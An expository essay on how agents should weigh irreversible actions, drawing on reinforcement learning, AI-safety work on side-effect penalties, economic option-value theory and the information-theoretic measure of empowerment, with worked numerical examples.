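# Progress and retained options: how an agent should weigh irreversible actions

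## What an agent gives up when it acts irreversibly

An action is irreversible if nobody can afterwards restore an earlier state, or something as good, with acceptable effort or expense. A shopper can remove a coat from an online basket with one click. Once the shopper has paid and the parcel has left the warehouse, getting the money back means repacking the coat, posting it and waiting for a refund. If the shop takes no returns, the shopper loses the money and whatever else it could have bought that month.

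Paying brought the shopper closer to owning a coat, but it also narrowed what the shopper could do next. *Progress* is how much of its present task an agent achieves, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. *Retained options* are whatever an agent or a person can still bring about after an action. Gaining one often means losing some of the other, and an agent that considers only progress will give up options freely because it gives their loss no weight.

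### Rewards, and what they leave out

The theory of sequential decisions has a small vocabulary for all this, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for what it does, uses the same one. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as "coat in basket, not yet paid". An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as paying. A *policy*, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number an agent collects for taking action a in state s, and it stands in for progress. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 today. The *value function* V gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows a given policy. The *Q-function*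 gives the same expected total for an agent that first takes some particular action and follows the policy only afterwards. In symbols, with p(s′ | s, a) for the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in the standard setting, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value from every state at once. Such a policy is called optimal, and a well-trained agent comes close to it.

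These formulas account for lost options. The second term of Q covers the reward the agent can still collect from the next state onwards, so an action that shuts the agent out of good states lowers Q, but only to the extent that r rewards what those states contain. If r rewards only the present job, losing everything outside that job leaves Q unchanged. Discounting can have nearly the same effect even when r rewards later jobs. At γ = 0.9, a job worth 10 that comes up twenty steps from now counts as about 1.2.

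*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives what is now the standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. With no reward for sparing the vase, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm beforehand.

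### Degrees of irreversibility

Research on automated planning began with a yes-or-no test of reversibility. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) counts an action as reversible if there is some way to undo all its effects. Taken literally, this test is too strict. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use a small grid puzzle in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, it can never get the box out. If it pushes the box sideways, it can walk round and push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so the original state is not exactly restored. The literal test therefore counts both pushes as irreversible. The definition above includes the words "or something as good" to avoid this problem.

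The test is also too lax, because it ignores what undoing costs. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a program that shops on a user's behalf. Every step costs 1 unit except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Undoing the step of putting an item in the basket costs 1. Undoing an order, which means getting the item back in the basket, costs 3 if the order has not shipped (cancel, search again, add again) and 12 if it has. Even the 12 assumes that the program succeeds in adding the item on the first try. The item may sell out while the program is adding it, and the program then has to search and try again, perhaps many times. As long as every attempt has a real chance of working, the program will eventually succeed, but there is no upper limit on the total cost.

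Reversing the order takes 3 units before the van leaves and 12 afterwards, even if the shopper does nothing in the meantime. A planner can therefore truthfully call the order reversible, although a user with 11 units to spend on correcting mistakes cannot count on reversing it.

Most writers on the subject distinguish about three degrees of reversibility: some actions can be undone exactly, some can be repaired with extra work, and some can't be repaired. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with programs that operate other software through the screen, gives an example of each. Ticking a box on a form can be undone before the form is sent, a mistaken notification can be cancelled by a second message, and deleting an account's archives is irreparable. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws similar lines for cases where a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, and summarizes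 its position as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". The agent applies an exact inverse if the action has one, and takes extra steps to compensate if it doesn't. If neither is possible, the unwanted effect remains.

The middle degree deserves some suspicion, because a cancellation message does not make anyone forget the first message or undo what people did in response to it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) make the general point in *Can You Undo It?* that an action someone can compensate for may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

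They also tie reversibility to a particular actor. On their account, an actor can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the actor can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose a trainee deletes a shared folder and the system administrator holds a backup. The administrator can restore the folder in five minutes, but the trainee can't restore it without the administrator. If the trainee had instead published the folder and outsiders had seen it, neither of them could use a backup to undo that.

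Restoring an earlier state can itself destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi mention a file that an agent has edited and a colleague has since worked on. Putting back the saved copy undoes the agent's edit but also erases the colleague's work, so whether the edit was reversible depends on whose position one considers.

### Three ways to cut a bracket

In an invented example of the conflict between progress and options, a workshop robot has to cut a bracket from the last sheet of aluminium on the shelf. Four other jobs, all equally likely, might come in next, and each needs a piece of the same sheet. The robot can cut the bracket in three ways. The fast route cuts through the centre of the sheet and leaves scraps usable for only one of the four jobs. The middle route works in from one side and leaves enough for two. The careful route, which takes longest, fits the bracket into a corner and leaves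 enough for any of the four.

| Route | Progress (units of reward) | Future tasks still possible | Chance that the next task is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Middle | 8 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Careful | 7 | 4 of 4 | 100% |

If the robot's reward covers only the bracket, its Q-values for the three routes are 10, 8 and 7, so it cuts through the centre. The calculation doesn't use the last two columns of the table.

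None of the three routes is simply a mistake by the usual test for agents with several objectives, which is whether another option dominates it. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), which is about lorries that must balance safety, time and energy use, defines one policy as dominating another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The fast route scores 10 on progress and 1 on options, the middle route 8 and 2, and the careful route 7 and 4. No route dominates another, because any route that scores higher on progress scores lower on options.

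All three routes therefore lie on the *frontier*, the set of policies for which an agent can make more progress only by retaining fewer options, and can retain more options only by making less progress. A fourth route that earned 7 and left two tasks possible would not be on the frontier, because the middle route earns 8 and also leaves two tasks possible.

The frontier rules out only wasteful choices. A workshop that closes for good tonight should take the 10 units and not worry about the scraps, while one with more customers waiting should probably choose the corner cut. Choosing among the three requires some idea of what it is worth to keep a task open. Economists call this option value, the expected gain from being able to choose later instead of committing now.

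The example simplifies the problem in several ways. It assumes a known list of equally likely future tasks, and the table counts them as equally important. The tasks are the workshop's, not the robot's, and the robot's owner may judge the cut differently from the customers waiting for those jobs. The cut is beyond repair only because this is the last sheet. If a supplier could deliver another tomorrow for a small fee, the fast route would drop to the second degree of irreversibility, and most of the conflict would disappear.

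### Where the ideas come from

Economists were the first to work on this problem, and they studied it through the development of wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, considered decisions such as how much wild land to develop now and how much to leave for later, when nobody yet knows what the land will be worth and development cannot be undone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, credits these two papers with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of what a decision-maker learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The OECD also notes that spending can be irreversible as well as damage, since a fishing fleet, for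 example, is hard to convert to another use.

A second line of research began in 2005 in artificial life, a field that uses simple simulated organisms to study how real ones behave. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure of how good a situation is that would work for any creature. They noted that sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a person's bank account all give their holders more possible next moves. Similarly, play in the board game Othello improved once people realised that having more legal moves is, on average, an advantage in itself. Their measure, empowerment, is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to what it later senses. To explain its appeal, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that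 they decide this without working through every occasion when they might need it.

The economists Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered a decision-maker who has something definite at stake but is unsure how large it is. Empowerment requires no stake, which makes it far easier to apply but leaves open whether anyone would want the options it counts.

The third line is AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that designers might penalise an agent for changing its surroundings or allow it only a limited "budget" of impact. They also considered penalising empowerment, which the artificial-life researchers wanted to increase, because an agent with less influence can do less damage. But they noted that such an agent might smash a vase to get rid of the option of smashing it later. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the work that followed,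 Naiff and Goel (2023) find that every such proposal needs a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model good enough to predict what an action will do.

Krakovna and colleagues use two cases to explain why a designer might penalize irreversible actions rather than forbid them. In one, an agent hurrying across a room can break a vase by walking through it or lose a little time going around it. In the other, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Neither the vase nor the eggs can be restored. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would protect the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however valuable the omelette is. A penalty that outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette, would let the agent make the omelette while still giving it a reason to go around the vase.

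For the workshop robot, such a charge would subtract λ units of reward for every future task that a cut rules out. The robot takes the fast route if λ is zero and the careful one if λ is very high, since the careful route rules out nothing and so still earns 7. The charge works reliably only if some value of λ leads an agent to the right point on the frontier, whichever point that is, and a designer who does not know what the next job will be can find that value.

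## Working out what an open option is worth

Ordinary expected values are enough to calculate what an open option is worth. In an invented example, a town council is considering draining a marsh for farmland, and the marsh could never be restored. If the soil is good, the farms will bring the town 100. If it is poor, they will fail and leave the town 60 worse off. The council thinks the two are equally likely, so draining now is worth half of 100 minus half of 60, or 20. Leaving the marsh alone is worth 0. If the council had to make a final decision today, it should drain the marsh.

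The council could also wait a year while a surveyor tests the soil. If the soil is good, the council drains the marsh and collects 100, which is worth 90 today at a discount factor of 0.9. If the soil is poor, the council leaves the marsh alone and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of 90, or 45, which is 25 more than draining now is worth.

The test by itself contributes slightly more than 25. If the council waited a year and learned nothing, it would face the same gamble as today, worth 20 next year and so 18 now. Waiting with the test is worth 27 more than waiting without it. The delay lowers the value by 2, from 20 to 18, so waiting with the test is worth 25 more than acting now.

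Waiting is better even if the council doesn't mind risk, because it can drop the project after bad news but could not restore the marsh after draining it. Waiting is still worth 30.6 if the soil test is right only four times out of five. Draining now is better only if the test is right less than about 65% of the time.

### Two definitions of option value

Economists have called both the 27 and the 25 "option value". Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them by writing down what each course of action is worth to planners with different amounts of foresight. His four quantities, applied to the marsh, are as follows.

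| Course of action | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drain now | V(1) | 20 |
| Never drain | Vⁿ(0) | 0 |
| Postpone, and decide later without new information | Vᵖ(0) | 18 |
| Postpone, and decide later after learning | Vˡ(0) | 45 |

The quasi-option value (QOV) of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry is the gain from learning, given that the decision-maker waits. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, instead compared the best plan for someone who can wait and learn with the best plan for someone who must act now or never. Traeger abbreviates their measure to DPOV:

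$$\text{QOV}=V^{l}(0)-V^{p}(0)=45-18=27$$

$$\text{DPOV}=\max\{V(1),V^{l}(0)\}-\max\{V(1),V^{n}(0)\}=45-20=25$$

Dixit and Pindyck's figure is the option value as the last section defined it, the expected gain from being able to choose later. Quasi-option value is the part of that gain that comes from learning. It can be larger than the total, as it is here, because delay also loses some value. Traeger (2014), *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, compares the two measures and draws the same distinction. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the decision-maker preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of preserving if the decision-maker learns.

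Quasi-option value is never negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves this from the fact that choosing after learning more does at least as well, on average, as choosing beforehand. A council that receives a soil report, for example, can always ignore it. Fisher also argued that the two definitions were equivalent, but Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with showing that they differ. Fisher's subtraction works only if a planner who expects no news would wait anyway. In the marsh example, that planner drains now because draining is worth 20 and waiting is worth 18, so the subtraction gives 25 instead of 27.

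The gap matters to anyone who hopes to correct a hasty decision by adding a single number. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chance, so its expected profit is 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, its quasi-option value is 0.45, and someone who compares only these two figures will go ahead. But the project would still be available next year, and that is worth 0.9 today even if nothing new is learned. Traeger calls this the simple option value. The two option values add up to 1.35, which is more than the expected profit, so the right decision is to wait. His general rule is to act now only if the expected profit exceeds the sum of both option values.

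"Option value" also has an older, separate meaning in environmental economics, which Fisher and the OECD both mention. Fisher explains that this value depends on people's aversion to risk and can be positive or negative.

### How far above its cost a project must be

The marsh brings in no income until the council drains it, so the council loses only the discount by waiting. Usually waiting also means going without something in the meantime. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chance, and will stay there. At 10% interest the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now gains $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm misses the first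 year's sale, so being able to wait is worth $86.

Pindyck also counts the $386 opportunity that building uses up as part of the factory's cost. The full cost is then $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory will bring in. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sale it would miss by waiting would be worth more than the protection against a low price.

In both examples the uncertainty ends after one year, but most prices keep changing, so a firm that waited until it knew everything would never build. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) asked how valuable a project must be before a firm should invest. They assumed that the project's value V changes by a random percentage at every moment, around a steady trend, and that the firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to get the project. Pindyck solves the same problem using r for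 the interest rate, σ for volatility (the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V), and δ for the payout rate (the finished project's yearly yield as a share of its value). A firm forgoes this payout while it waits.

Write F(V) for the worth of the opportunity to invest. While the firm waits, the opportunity pays nothing, so its expected growth has to match the interest on the money it represents. That condition gives

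$$\tfrac12\sigma^2V^2F''(V)+(r-\delta)VF'(V)-rF(V)=0$$

and functions of the form F(V) = AV^β solve it. At the threshold V\*, where the firm invests, the opportunity must be worth exactly the profit, so AV\*^β = V\* − I. The two curves must also have the same slope there, so βAV\*^(β−1) = 1, since otherwise the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or later. Combining the two conditions gives

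$$V^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I,\qquad \beta=\frac12-\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

With interest and payout rates of 4% and volatility of 20%, σ² is also 0.04, so β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2 and V\* = 2I. The firm should therefore wait to invest until the project is worth twice its cost. When the project is worth only what it costs, investing now would earn nothing, but the right to invest later is already worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

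The journal version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), reports that waiting until benefits are twice the cost is optimal "for reasonable parameter values". The factor of two depends heavily on those values. At an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives these thresholds, as multiples of cost.

| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 2.76 | 1.78 |

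More uncertainty raises the threshold because the firm gains from rises in V and can avoid losses from falls by not investing. It also raises the value of the opportunity to invest, so a firm can become more valuable while building less. Pindyck thinks this explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid record sums for the right to drill while cutting development spending. Oil prices had fallen, but future prices had become more uncertain.

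A higher payout rate lowers the threshold, because waiting costs more. A greater risk that the opportunity will suddenly become worthless, for instance because someone else brings out a better product, also lowers it. A rise in the interest rate r raises the threshold if the payout rate is held constant, as in Pindyck's version, but lowers it if the project's expected growth is held constant, as in McDonald and Siegel's.

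The formula also assumes that the firm always knows V, that the offer never expires and that none of the cost is recoverable. Anyone applying it to another kind of irreversible action needs reason to think those assumptions hold. They also need a figure for volatility, which is hard to get for an action nobody has taken before.

### Menus and uncertain tastes

The council and the firm are unsure about the world, but they know what they want. Someone can also want to keep options open because they are unsure of their own wishes. Ahn and Sarver (2021) use the example of a diner who doesn't know whether she will feel like salad or steak this evening, so she prefers a restaurant that serves both.

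Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and a dish from it later. He assumed they like a menu at least as much as any part of it, and he allowed them to strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone who knew which dish they would want could not have that preference, since one of the two menus would already contain the dish. Kreps proved that such choices can still be consistent, because the person chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes.

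Suppose the diner is equally likely to be in the mood for salad or steak, and that the dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 on average. One that serves both is worth 10, because she orders after finding out her mood. The flexibility is worth 3, for the same reason that the soil test was worth something. Adding a soup worth 3 to her in either mood would lengthen the menu without making it more valuable.

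It is tempting to read people's beliefs about their future off the menus they choose. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains that the standard models don't allow this, because they cannot tell beliefs apart from tastes. The reason lies in Kreps's formula, which Sadowski writes in an earlier draft as

$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\,\max_{x\in A}u_s(x)$$

Here A is the menu, μ(s) is the chance of mood s, and u_s(x) is what dish x is worth in that mood. Only the product of μ and u affects how the diner ranks menus. If steak moods were half as likely but mattered twice as much, with a matching change for salad moods, the ranking would stay the same. *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, by Gorno and Natenzon, shows that anyone who never prefers a smaller menu can even be described without probabilities, as an extreme pessimist about their own tastes.

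More evidence can settle the matter. Sadowski lets the choice of menu depend on events that an observer can see. Ahn and Sarver combine the choice of menu with what people later order from it, which lets them recover both the probabilities and the strength of the tastes. They can also describe a person who completely overlooked a taste that later turned up. So a person's wish for flexibility is evidence of what an option is worth to them, but the person can be mistaken, and an observer who sees only the menus can't tell how likely the person thinks they are to use the option.

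### Why a complete value function already counts options

If flexibility is worth something, it might seem that a designer should pay an agent extra for keeping options open. An agent with the right reward and the right model of the world needs no such payment. Its best achievable value from a state s satisfies what is known as the Bellman equation, here in the notation of the last section:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

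V(s′) on the right-hand side is the value of the best choice the agent can make after it has seen which state it is in. In the marsh example, let the state include what the council knows. After the survey, the state is either "good soil", worth 100, or "poor soil", worth 0. The equation then gives 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 0) = 45 for waiting and 20 for draining now. The 45 already includes the whole benefit of the option. Krishna and Sadowski establish the same connection in the other direction, showing that a preference for flexibility in decisions that unfold over time can take the form of Bellman equations.

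The value of waiting already includes the value of the option, so adding a bonus for flexibility would count the option twice. Suppose the town would lose only 8, instead of 60, if the soil were poor. Draining now is then worth 46 and waiting is worth 45, so the council should drain. The quasi-option value is 3.6, which is 45 less the 41.4 that waiting would be worth without the survey. If someone adds this 3.6 to the value of waiting, the total is 48.6 and the council waits. Its *regret*, the reward it loses by not following the best policy, is 1.

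Li (2026) takes the opposite view in *Metis AI*, arguing that systems that maximise expected value will systematically give too little weight to quasi-option value, and so commit too early, because they treat a decision as a one-shot calculation. That is true of a council that compares 20 with 0 and never considers waiting, but a council that maximises expected value over both years compares 20 with 45. Pindyck's threshold of twice the cost also comes from maximising expected value. Li's criticism is fair for programs that score each action only by its immediate result, but the fault there is in how the designer set up the calculation.

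A learning program may still need an extra reward term to make it explore while it doesn't know how its surroundings work, though a program with a correct model doesn't need one. Dianetti, Ferrari and Xu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Real Option Models*, study a firm deciding when to leave a market for a lump sum. If the firm knows all the relevant quantities, the best policy is to leave the first time a market indicator falls to a certain level, and leaving at random moments can't improve on that. A program that always followed such a rule would learn little about the alternatives, so they add a reward for randomness, which makes the program gather information by leaving in different situations. As they reduce the weight on that reward to zero, the program's rule approaches the original threshold.

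A separate term for options is useful because designers usually lack a complete reward and a correct model. The workshop robot from the last section cut through the middle of the aluminium sheet because its reward covered only the bracket. Suppose the next job is worth 5 after discounting, and the designer includes it in the reward. The fast cut then scores 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 11.25, the middle one 10.5 and the careful one 12, so the robot makes the careful cut even without a penalty for lost options. A designer who cannot include the next job in the reward can use such a penalty instead, and its right size depends on how likely new tasks are and what they are worth.

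The same applies to an agent that ignores future information. A council that replaces next year's uncertain harvest with today's average will value waiting at 18 and drain the marsh for 20. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this. Adding 27 to the value of waiting corrects the mistake exactly. But calculating the 27 requires solving the full problem, including the survey, and anyone who has done that could simply tell the council to wait. In practice, then, a bonus for keeping options open is mostly an estimate for cases where nobody can do the full calculation.

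A reward can also leave out effects on other people. If draining the marsh would ruin a fishery downstream, and the council counts only its own town's income, neither the 20 nor the 45 includes the loss to the fishermen. Better forecasts of the town's income will not correct this omission.

Sometimes nobody can write a complete objective because the people concerned have not yet worked out what they want. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange. They see only two options, splitting it or fighting for it, until they talk and discover that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni model this as dividing a vaguely described action into more precise versions. They assume that people don't expect reconsidering to raise or lower their valuation of the original action on average,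 and that people think the precise versions might differ in value. Under fairly broad conditions, reconsidering before acting then has a positive expected value, because a person who can tell the versions apart can pick the better one. An agent that treats its present objective as final assigns no value to this kind of pause. The formula for the gain leaves out the time the pause takes, so any loss from delay has to be subtracted.

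### When fewer options are better

In the marsh example, the prospect of learning made it better to keep the option open. That conclusion is safe for many all-or-nothing decisions, but Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard results need changing when development can come in any amount. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition under which the prospect of learning favours flexibility. When the condition fails, people who expect to learn more may sensibly keep less in reserve.

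A hypothetical reservoir shows why. It holds three units of water, and each unit released now is worth 10. Next season one of two villages, with equal chance, will need a unit and will lose 50 if it goes without. If the managers must send water before they know which village needs it, they should keep two units, one for each village, and release one now, for a total of 10. Keeping only one unit would leave an even chance of losing 50 and bring the expected total down to −5. If the managers will find out before they have to send the water, they can keep one unit and release two now, for a total of 20. They can use more water now when they expect to learn which village needs it, because they no longer have to keep a unit for each.

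*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that learning favours flexibility whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, and that this happens more widely than economists had thought. The reservoir doesn't meet that condition, because knowing which village needs water is worth 25 to managers who have kept one unit and nothing to managers who have kept two. The paper also finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The reservoir case is somewhat similar, because a dry village causes such a large loss.

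Waiting may also teach a decision-maker nothing. In *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem*, Tolonen-Weckström (2026) models an investor who buys a company in stages and sees more of its hidden past after each purchase. The marsh could present a similar problem if the council could test the soil only by draining a tenth of it. Draining that tenth is worth 2 on average. There is an even chance that it does well, in which case the council can drain the rest next year, which is worth 81 today. The whole plan is therefore worth 42.5, compared with 18 for waiting without learning. A small irreversible step is far better here than keeping every option open, but only because the council can take it without committing the whole marsh.

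Even when waiting brings information, the delay can lose more value than the information adds. Draining the marsh now is better than waiting for the survey if the discount factor is below 0.4, meaning that a year's delay removes more than 60% of the value. A more likely danger is that the opportunity disappears. Pindyck's examples are a patent or mineral lease about to expire, and a rival about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The council should drain the marsh now if the chance that someone else will take it during the year, whatever the survey finds, is more than five in nine.

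In all these cases the option itself does no harm, even if it isn't worth keeping, but some options do harm just by being available. A diner who expects to give in to temptation may choose a restaurant that doesn't serve steak, and so prefer a smaller menu to one with the same dishes plus steak. Kreps's assumption excludes this preference. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend his theory to people who sometimes prefer to limit their own choices, and find that such people also choose as if they had coherent beliefs about what they might later want.

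A second reason to close an option is that doing so can change how other people act. The economist Thomas Schelling is the best-known writer on such cases. For example, soldiers might hold a river bank with a bridge behind them. Keeping the bank is worth 10 to them, retreating 0 and fighting −20. While the bridge stands, the enemy attacks because it knows the soldiers would rather retreat than fight. If the soldiers burn the bridge in view of the enemy, it expects a hard fight and stays away. The soldiers gain 10 by destroying an option they would have used. The burning has to be irreversible, because an enemy that thought the soldiers could quickly rebuild the bridge would still attack.

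Information can backfire in the same way. London and Mohseni note that free evidence can hurt when other people respond to someone having acquired it. The statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence never hurts does not cover such cases.

An agent whose model includes the enemy's response will burn the bridge without special instruction, since its value function assigns 10 to burning it and 0 to leaving it. A penalty of more than 10 for giving up the retreat would make the same agent leave the bridge standing and lose the riverbank.

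## Choosing a measure of retained options

To penalize an agent for losing options, designers need to measure the options it has before and after an action. The workshop robot's table used the simplest measure, a count of the jobs each cut left possible. Counting was good enough there because the jobs were few and equally likely, and the robot was certain to complete any job it had the metal for. A count can mislead when any of those conditions fails, and researchers have proposed several other measures. The measures all rank the three cuts in the same order when the robot's blade is reliable, but they give different rankings when it is unreliable.

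### Counting reachable states

The simplest general measure is the number of different states an agent can be in after n actions. On an open grid, a robot that can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, can be in any of 5 squares after one turn and any of 61 after five. Walls reduce the number. In the 10-by-10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used to illustrate empowerment, the robot can reach 46 squares in five turns from the best starting point and 11 from the worst.

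The squares with high counts also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so looking five steps ahead gave some information about the whole maze. Nobody has worked out how generally this holds. It fails when something important lies just out of range, such as a box the robot could push with one more step.

Counting the states an agent can still reach reveals some irreversible losses. A robot that pushes a box into a corner loses every state in which the box stands somewhere else, however many steps it takes afterwards. But a count ignores how reliably the agent can reach each state, so a state it reaches one time in a thousand has the same weight as one it can reach whenever it likes.

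A count also depends on how finely the designer describes the world. Suppose the only job still possible after the fast cut is a name plate, which the robot can paint in any of eight colours. The middle cut leaves enough metal for a hook or a hinge, both unpainted. The fast cut leaves one reachable outcome if the description of the state omits colour and eight if it includes colour, while the middle cut leaves two either way. Including colour is reasonable because a customer might care about it. The designer has to decide which differences matter by some means other than counting.

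### Empowerment

Empowerment corrects for reliability by using information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y, so I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). If X is the signal someone sends and Y is the signal that arrives, the *channel capacity* is the highest mutual information they can reach by changing how often they send each signal.

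Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the signal sent and the state it later observes as the signal received. For n steps from state s, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n\mid s)$$

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its possible action sequences. The agent never has to act out the best mixture, which is used only to measure how much influence it could have.

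In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state. Knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information is H(S). H(S) is highest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. If each open job is one outcome that the robot can choose to bring about, the fast cut leaves log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the middle cut 1 bit and the careful cut 2 bits.

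With a logarithmic measure, the size of a loss depends on the fraction of options lost. A person who goes from four possible jobs to two loses 1 bit, and so does a person who goes from two to one or a firm that goes from a thousand possible products to five hundred.

Noise lowers empowerment because it leaves the outcome uncertain even after the agent has acted. Suppose the robot's blade slips on the small pieces that the careful cut allows, so that the robot makes the piece it intended 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. All four outcomes are reachable, so the count is still 4. But about 1.36 bits of uncertainty remain after the robot chooses, which reduces empowerment from 2 bits to 0.64. That is less than the 1 bit from the middle cut, if the robot can make either of the larger pieces every time it tries.

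Empowerment includes only the effects that the agent can observe. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in the middle of an open grid and varied whether the robot could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position. A box that was too heavy to push lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the robot could sense it, because it blocked the robot's movement. When the robot could push the box but not sense it, its five-step empowerment was the same everywhere. When it could do both, empowerment was highest near the box, because the robot could distinguish walks that ended on the same square but left the box in different places. An agent that monitors its own empowerment will therefore miss the loss of any option whose effects it cannot observe.

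### Computing empowerment

With noise, the best mixture of actions is no longer obvious. The standard way to find it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. In a hypothetical case, a robot stands outside a storeroom with two doors, one of which a guard will unlock at random. The robot has to decide beforehand whether to head for a door or stay outside. Heading for either door gets it inside half the time, so the two choices can count as one action, "go".

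The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Take some mixture p(a) that gives every action a chance, such as an equal one.
2. Work out how often each outcome would then occur, q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a).
3. For each action, compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/q(s)], which measures how far that action's outcomes differ from the overall mix.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescale so that the chances add up to 1, and return to step 2.

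The calculation starts from an equal mixture of staying and going, which would put the robot inside 25% of the time. The value of d is 0.42 for staying and 0.21 for going, and their average, 0.31 bits, is the first estimate of empowerment. True empowerment always lies between this average and the largest d, so here it must be between 0.31 and 0.42. The next mixture is 54% staying and 46% going, which raises the estimate to 0.317. The estimates settle at 0.322 bits, with the robot staying 60% of the time. The value of d is then the same for both actions, so no other mixture can give a higher estimate.

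Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many action sequences. A robot with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. In a deterministic maze, a program can avoid most of this work by tracking only the squares reached, of which there are never more than 100. When actions have noisy results, it has to treat each sequence as a separate signal. In 2011, Anthony and colleagues suggested keeping only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and building longer ones from where those end.

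The formula also assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before the first step. If the robot in the example can see which door the guard has unlocked before it moves, it can choose whether to end up inside or outside, so it has 1 bit of influence instead of 0.32. The usual version of empowerment leaves out this ability to respond to new information, which is what quasi-option value measures. A version with feedback exists, but it takes more computation.

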